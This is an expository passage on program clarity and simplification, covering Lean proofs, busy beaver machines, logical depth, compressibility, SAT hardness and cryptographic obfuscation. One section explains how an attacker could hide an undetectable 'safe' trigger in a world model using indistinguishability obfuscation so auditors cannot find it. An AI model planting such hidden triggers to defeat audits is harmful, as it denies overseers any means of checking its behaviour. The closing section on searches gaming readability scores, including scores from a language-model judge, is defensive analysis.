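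Simplifying a proof allows more freedom than refactoring a code hypothesis, which has to preserve every prediction. A new proof may take any route to the same theorem, and Lean can check it without reference to the old one. Several independent programs accepted the compact proof, so nobody had to understand it to know that it was still valid. In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2026) train language models to simplify machine-written proofs of a few thousand lines, which they also consider too long for people to follow.

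The readable version has about four times as much code as the compact one and comes with explanations and a guide to its parts. But when the two versions appeared, no mathematician had read either from start to finish. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) comments that cutting the code has not made the proof easy to understand.

Mathematicians have also been writing accounts in ordinary prose. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo explains the main argument in 15 steps. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes two much fuller accounts, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, which link each mathematical step to the checked code. AI systems helped write both, and no independent human reviewer has yet checked either in full. The computer checks only the code, so a mistake in the prose could mislead readers about a correct proof.

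## Where shorter programs are not clearer

Even the people who shortened the Riemann proof published a longer version for readers, so they did not treat the shortest text as the clearest. Penalties on length still remove a lot of useless code. But some short programs are obscure, some predictions have no short program, and no procedure can find the clearest version of every program. A search can also find programs with better complexity scores that are no easier to understand.

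### Ten instructions and 47 million steps

A Turing machine is an imaginary computer that works on an endless tape of cells, each containing 0 or 1. It is always in one of a fixed number of states. At every step, the state and the symbol in the current cell determine what the machine writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. The following machine has five states and starts in state A on a tape of zeros.

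| State | If the cell contains 0 | If the cell contains 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | write 1, go right, switch to B | write 1, go left, switch to C |
| B | write 1, go right, switch to C | write 1, go right, stay in B |
| C | write 1, go right, switch to D | write 0, go left, switch to E |
| D | write 1, go left, switch to A | write 1, go left, stay in D |
| E | stop | write 0, go left, switch to A |

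There are 21¹⁰ possible tables of this kind, so one can be specified in 44 bits, which is less than six letters of ordinary text take up. In its first seven steps, the machine writes four 1s and erases two of them. It stops after 47,176,870 steps, a number that a reader could not guess by looking at the table.

Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the machine in 1989. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the computer-checked proof, released in 2024, that no five-state machine runs longer before stopping. The proof had to settle whether each of 181,385,789 machines ever stops. The part showing that one of them, Skelet #17, never stops takes almost 7,000 lines.

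A longer program can be much clearer. *Marxen's list of BB(6) Candidates, 17th August 2000* (Marxen, 2000) cites a 1993 paper by Pascal Michel that links busy beaver machines to arithmetic problems. This loop summarises the record-holder's behaviour, where `n` is the length of a row of 1s on the tape.

```python
n = 0
while n % 3 != 2:
    if n % 3 == 0:
        n = (5*n + 18) // 3
    else:
        n = (5*n + 22) // 3
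```

The values of `n` are 0, 6, 16, 34 and so on up to 12,284, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. A patient person can work through the 14 rounds by hand. The loop is about three times as long as the usual 34-character notation for the table, so a penalty on character count would favour the table.

### A clear program with an unknown future

Sometimes every line of a program is clear, but nobody knows what the program will eventually do. One example is Antihydra, a six-state machine discovered in 2024. BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* gives an equivalent Python program, shown here without its comments.

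```python
h = 8
c = 0
while c != -1:
    if h % 2 == 0:
        c += 2
    else:
        c -= 1
    h += h//2
```

Suppose this were a code hypothesis about a device that sounds an alarm when `c` reaches −1. A reader can easily predict the first few rounds: `h` goes from 8 to 12, 18, 27 and 40, while `c` rises to 2, 4 and 6 and then drops to 5. But nobody knows whether the alarm will ever sound. It will sound only if the odd values of `h` at some point outnumber the even ones by more than two to one.

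`c` will almost certainly never reach −1. If odd and even values came up like heads and tails, `c` would gain half a point per round on average. Let x be the chance that `c` ever falls below its present value. Half the time it drops at once, and half the time it rises by 2 and must then fall by 3, one point at a time, with chance x for each point. So x = ½ + ½x³, and the solution below 1 is x = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. From a value of n, the chance of ever reaching −1 is 0.618 multiplied by itself n + 1 times. According to BusyBeaverWiki, simulations have covered 2³⁸ rounds, by which point `c` was above 137 billion. From there, the chance of reaching −1 would be a decimal with more than 28 billion zeros before the first nonzero digit.

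This estimate isn't a proof, because nobody has shown that the odd and even values behave like coin tosses. Blanchard and colleagues expect a proof to be very hard because the question resembles the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve even numbers and turn an odd number x into 3x + 1. John Conway proved in 1972 that no algorithm can answer such questions for every rule of this general type.

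AI systems can now turn some obscure tables of instructions into clear rules. *At the Limits of Computability* (Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that runs a machine, looks for repeating patterns on its tape, and has a language model guess the arithmetic behind them. The system then proves the guess in Lean. It found exact, compact rules for eleven six-state machines that had no documented analysis, but no one yet knows whether any of them ever stops. Rewriting a program can make it easier to understand without settling what it will eventually do. Even with the clearest version of Antihydra written so far, it is unknown whether the machine stops.

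### Logical depth

The physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure for the computation packed into a short description. He calls it logical depth. In *what increases when a self organizing system organizes itself* (2012), Bennett describes it as the amount of "number-crunching" needed to produce an object from a description of nearly minimal size. For some data x and a margin of b bits, a common definition is

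depth_b(x) = the shortest running time of any program p that prints x and is at most K(x) + b bits long

where K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x. *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs* uses a closely related version, which considers every program for x that nobody could compress by more than b bits.

A million zeros are shallow because a short program prints them quickly. A million coin tosses are shallow too, since the shortest program is little more than a copy of the data and only has to print it. Thompson's table for king and queen against king and rook is likely to be much deeper. The rules of chess are short, but using them to work out the best result in every position takes a long calculation.

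Logical depth counts only the work that every nearly shortest program for an output has to do, so an output isn't deep just because one program computes it slowly. A loop that adds up the first n odd numbers takes n rounds, but `n * n` is shorter and gives the same result with one multiplication.

When a program reaches a prediction only through a long calculation, a reader who wants to know why the prediction holds can retrace the calculation or study a longer program that stores useful intermediate results. The named sub-concepts in Shapiro's chess program are such results, and they spare the reader a search through thousands of continuations. A length penalty discourages these additions because it counts the extra text but not the work the text saves.

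Logical depth isn't a practical score for readability, because nobody can compute it in general without knowing the length of the shortest program. It also treats all computation alike, although a billion identical additions may be easy to summarise even if every short program has to perform them.

### Predictions with no short program

Most possible sets of predictions have no short program at all, as a simple count shows. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits. Shortening one by more than 10 bits means finding a program of at most n − 11 bits that prints it. The number of such programs is at most

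1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−11) = 2^(n−10) − 1

and each prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 can be shortened by more than 10 bits. This holds in every programming language, although which strings are the lucky ones depends on the language.

A code hypothesis that gives yes-or-no predictions for 1,000 situations can be written as a table of 1,000 bits. Fewer than one in 1,024 such tables has a program shorter than 990 bits. Allowing mistakes makes shorter programs possible, but only to a limited extent. If a program may be wrong in up to 100 of the 1,000 situations, it can stand in for at most about 2⁴⁶⁹ tables, so all the programs of up to 520 bits together cover less than one table in 1,024.

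These figures describe all possible tables, but the tables found in the world aren't a random sample of them. A short formula describes how a stone falls, but probably no short formula gives the colours of the front doors along a street, and a hypothesis that predicts all of them may have to list them. Failing to find a short program doesn't show that none exists.

### Why noisy data often has a simple model

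Counting programs may make us too pessimistic about finding simple rules for ordinary data. Suppose a bank has records of 1,000 borrowers and wants to predict who will repay. An exact list of who repaid may be nearly incompressible because repayment depends partly on illness and luck. But no model could have predicted those effects, and a rule based on income and past debts may predict repayment as well as a far more complicated one.

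Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, explain why this happens so often. They observe that very different learning methods perform about equally well on many datasets. In their terms, the Rashomon set is the set of models nearly as good as the best one, and the Rashomon ratio is that set's share of all the models under consideration. If the ratio is large, many models are good, and a simple one may well be among them.

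For example, suppose 1% of the models in a large class are good, and 500 models in the class are simple. If the simple models were a random sample of the class, the chance that none of them was good would be 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. Real simple models are not a random sample, so the argument depends on assuming that they are spread widely enough among the complicated ones. Semenova and colleagues rely on assumptions of this sort to prove that simpler accurate models exist.

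Noise makes the argument stronger. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) argues that noisy data leads to simpler models with large Rashomon ratios. It also reports that, across 19 datasets, the ratio fell as decision trees and linear models became more complex. One reason is that a good shallow tree can grow into many bad deeper trees, while bad shallow trees seldom grow into good ones. To apply this reasoning, a practitioner only needs to suspect that the data is noisy, not know how noisy it is.

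The assumptions fit tables of noisy records best, especially when the columns are already familiar to people, such as age and income. They fit Sokoban or the small chess-like game poorly, because the rules of those games contain no noise to ignore. Under a generous definition of "nearly as good", even the losing program without the tiebreak would qualify. The evidence also concerns models whose simplicity is measured by counting their parts, such as shallow trees, and includes no tests with readers.

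### No simplifier works on everything

Even if a clear version of a program exists, finding it may be infeasible. No algorithm can find the shortest program for every set of predictions, because that would amount to computing Kolmogorov complexity. The difficulty doesn't disappear when programs are so limited that they always stop. Consider formulas that combine yes-or-no variables with "and", "or" and "not", such as

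(a or b) and (a or not b) and (not a or b) and (not a or not b)

Each of the four settings of a and b makes one bracket false, so the formula is never true. On almost any view of clarity, its clearest equivalent is the single word "false". A perfect simplifier would therefore have to recognise every formula that is never true.

That task is coNP-complete. A fast method for it would also give a fast method for every question where one easily checked counterexample proves the answer is no, such as whether two circuits always agree or whether a branch in a loop-free program is dead code. "Fast" means polynomial time, where the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the formula's length. Most researchers believe no such method exists. Trying every setting of 100 variables, at a billion settings a second, would take about 40 trillion years.

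The exact difficulty is less certain than it was. In October 2026 AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic found algorithms that refute the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture from 1999 about a standard version of this problem called 3-SAT. For n variables, the new algorithms take

2^(O(n log log n / √(log n)))

steps. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, point out that the exponent still grows almost as fast as n, which is far from polynomial time. They show that most of the conclusions drawn from the refuted conjecture survive with slightly smaller exponents if an older conjecture from 1990 is true. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) calculates that algorithms of this type gain nothing on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. Nobody could ever write down a formula of that size.

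### Programs built to resist simplification

Cryptographers have studied a harder case, in which somebody deliberately hides how a program works. In 2001 Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no method can turn every program into a black box that reveals nothing except its outputs. They also defined a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. It requires that when two circuits have the same size and give the same output for every input, no fast method can tell which of them an obfuscated version came from.

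Suppose a fast tool could recover a clear circuit A from O(A), and let B be a muddled circuit of the same size that computes the same function. The tool would have to recover A from O(B) almost as often, because otherwise its failures could be used to tell O(A) from O(B), which the definition rules out. Anyone could then clarify B by obfuscating it and running the tool on the result. A tool that undid this obfuscation for every clear circuit would therefore be close to the perfect simplifier, which probably doesn't exist.

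An attacker could also use the technique to hide a trigger in a world model. Let G be a pseudorandom generator, a function that expands a short secret key into a longer string that looks random to any fast test. The attacker adds a branch that predicts "safe" if G(input) equals a stored string y. There are two ways to choose y:

- If the attacker makes y from a secret key, that key activates the branch.
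- If y is truly random, almost certainly no key produces it, so the branch is dead code and the program behaves exactly like one without it.

After obfuscation, no fast method can distinguish the program with the dead branch from a clean program padded to the same size. No fast method can distinguish the dead branch from the working trigger either, because both values of y look random. So an auditor couldn't find out whether the trigger exists by reading the program or testing it.

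Researchers proposed ways to build such an obfuscator from 2013 onwards, but others kept breaking them, according to SoylentNews' *Computer Scientists Achieve 'Crown Jewel' of Cryptography*. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, a paper presented at a conference in 2021, proved that one exists if four problems are hard enough:

- telling related elements from unrelated ones in certain algebraic groups that come in pairs (SXDH)
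- solving linear equations when every equation contains a small random error (learning with errors, or LWE)
- solving linear equations when a small fraction of them are completely wrong (learning parity with noise, or LPN)
- telling the output of some very simple pseudorandom generator from random bits, when each output bit depends on only a fixed number of input bits.

All four must withstand attacks that run much longer than polynomial time. Nobody has proved that any of them does, and a large quantum computer would break the first. The second belongs to lattice cryptography, where AI has recently changed some opinions. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026) reports that on November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on problems that use structured lattices. But three companion papers raised the company's confidence in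 unstructured lattices, the kind Jain and colleagues rely on. Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* reports that the cryptographer Christopher Peikert also thinks unstructured designs now look more secure.

Such an obfuscator is far too slow to use. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, estimates that the provably secure schemes would take longer than the lifetime of the universe to run, according to *Vitalik Buterin gizli oylama için yeni bir kriptografi yolu önerdi*. Nobody searching for a code hypothesis will produce one of these programs by accident.

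All these theorems concern the worst case. They show that any simplifier will fail on some programs or take too long, but language models may never write those programs. Five-state Turing machines offer an encouraging precedent. No algorithm can decide for every Turing machine whether it stops, but general methods settled all but 13 of the 181,385,789 five-state machines in the proof. The other 13 needed individual proofs. A reader of a code hypothesis also needs only a version that is clear enough, not the clearest one possible. Finding one may be as easy as deleting the unused fields from PatchWorld's household program.

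### Better scores without better programs

A search that penalises complexity measures it with a particular score, and a program's score can fall without the program becoming clearer. Here are four ways to calculate the number of days in a month from its number (1 to 12), ignoring leap years.

```python
def plain(month):
    if month == 2:
        return 28
    if month in (4, 6, 9, 11):
        return 30
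    return 31

def dense(month):
    return 28 + (month + month//8) % 2 + 2 % month + 2*(1//month)

def packed(month):
    return 28 + 62648012 // 4**month % 4

def imported(month):
    return days_in(month)
```

All four versions give the same answers. The dense version relies on arithmetic coincidences. For instance, `2 % month` is 0 for January and February and 2 for every other month. The packed version stores all 12 answers as the digits of one base-4 number and uses a formula to pick out the right digit. The imported version calls a library function, which must contain its own method.

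The line counts in the table exclude each function's first line. The scores are from the section on measuring readability, with `if`, `in` and `return` counted as operators.

| Version | Lines | Cyclomatic complexity | Halstead effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 5 | 3 | 140 |
| Dense | 1 | 1 | 332 |
| Packed | 1 | 1 | 99 |
| Imported | 1 | 1 | 4.8 |

The plain version is the easiest to understand, but it scores worst on lines and branches and third best on effort. A search that minimised any of these scores would replace it.

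Using several measures together catches some of these tricks. The dense version looks simple by lines and branches, but not by Halstead effort. The imported version loses its advantage if the score includes all the code that the program runs, except functions that readers already know. But these measures still miss the packed version. Its long constant takes only 26 bits to write in binary, so even counting every digit wouldn't add much to its complexity score.

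Testing both versions on readers would quickly show that the packed one is harder to understand. Readers of the plain version can say which months have 30 days, or what to change if June gained a day, but readers of the packed version would have to decode the number first. Designers can run this test only on the few candidates left at the end of a search.

A search can produce such programs without anyone intending it, as DisCo's results without the Validator showed. The same could happen when a language model judges clarity, if the search keeps whatever wording or layout that model scores highly. Designers can reduce this risk by keeping the final test, and the people who take it, out of the search.
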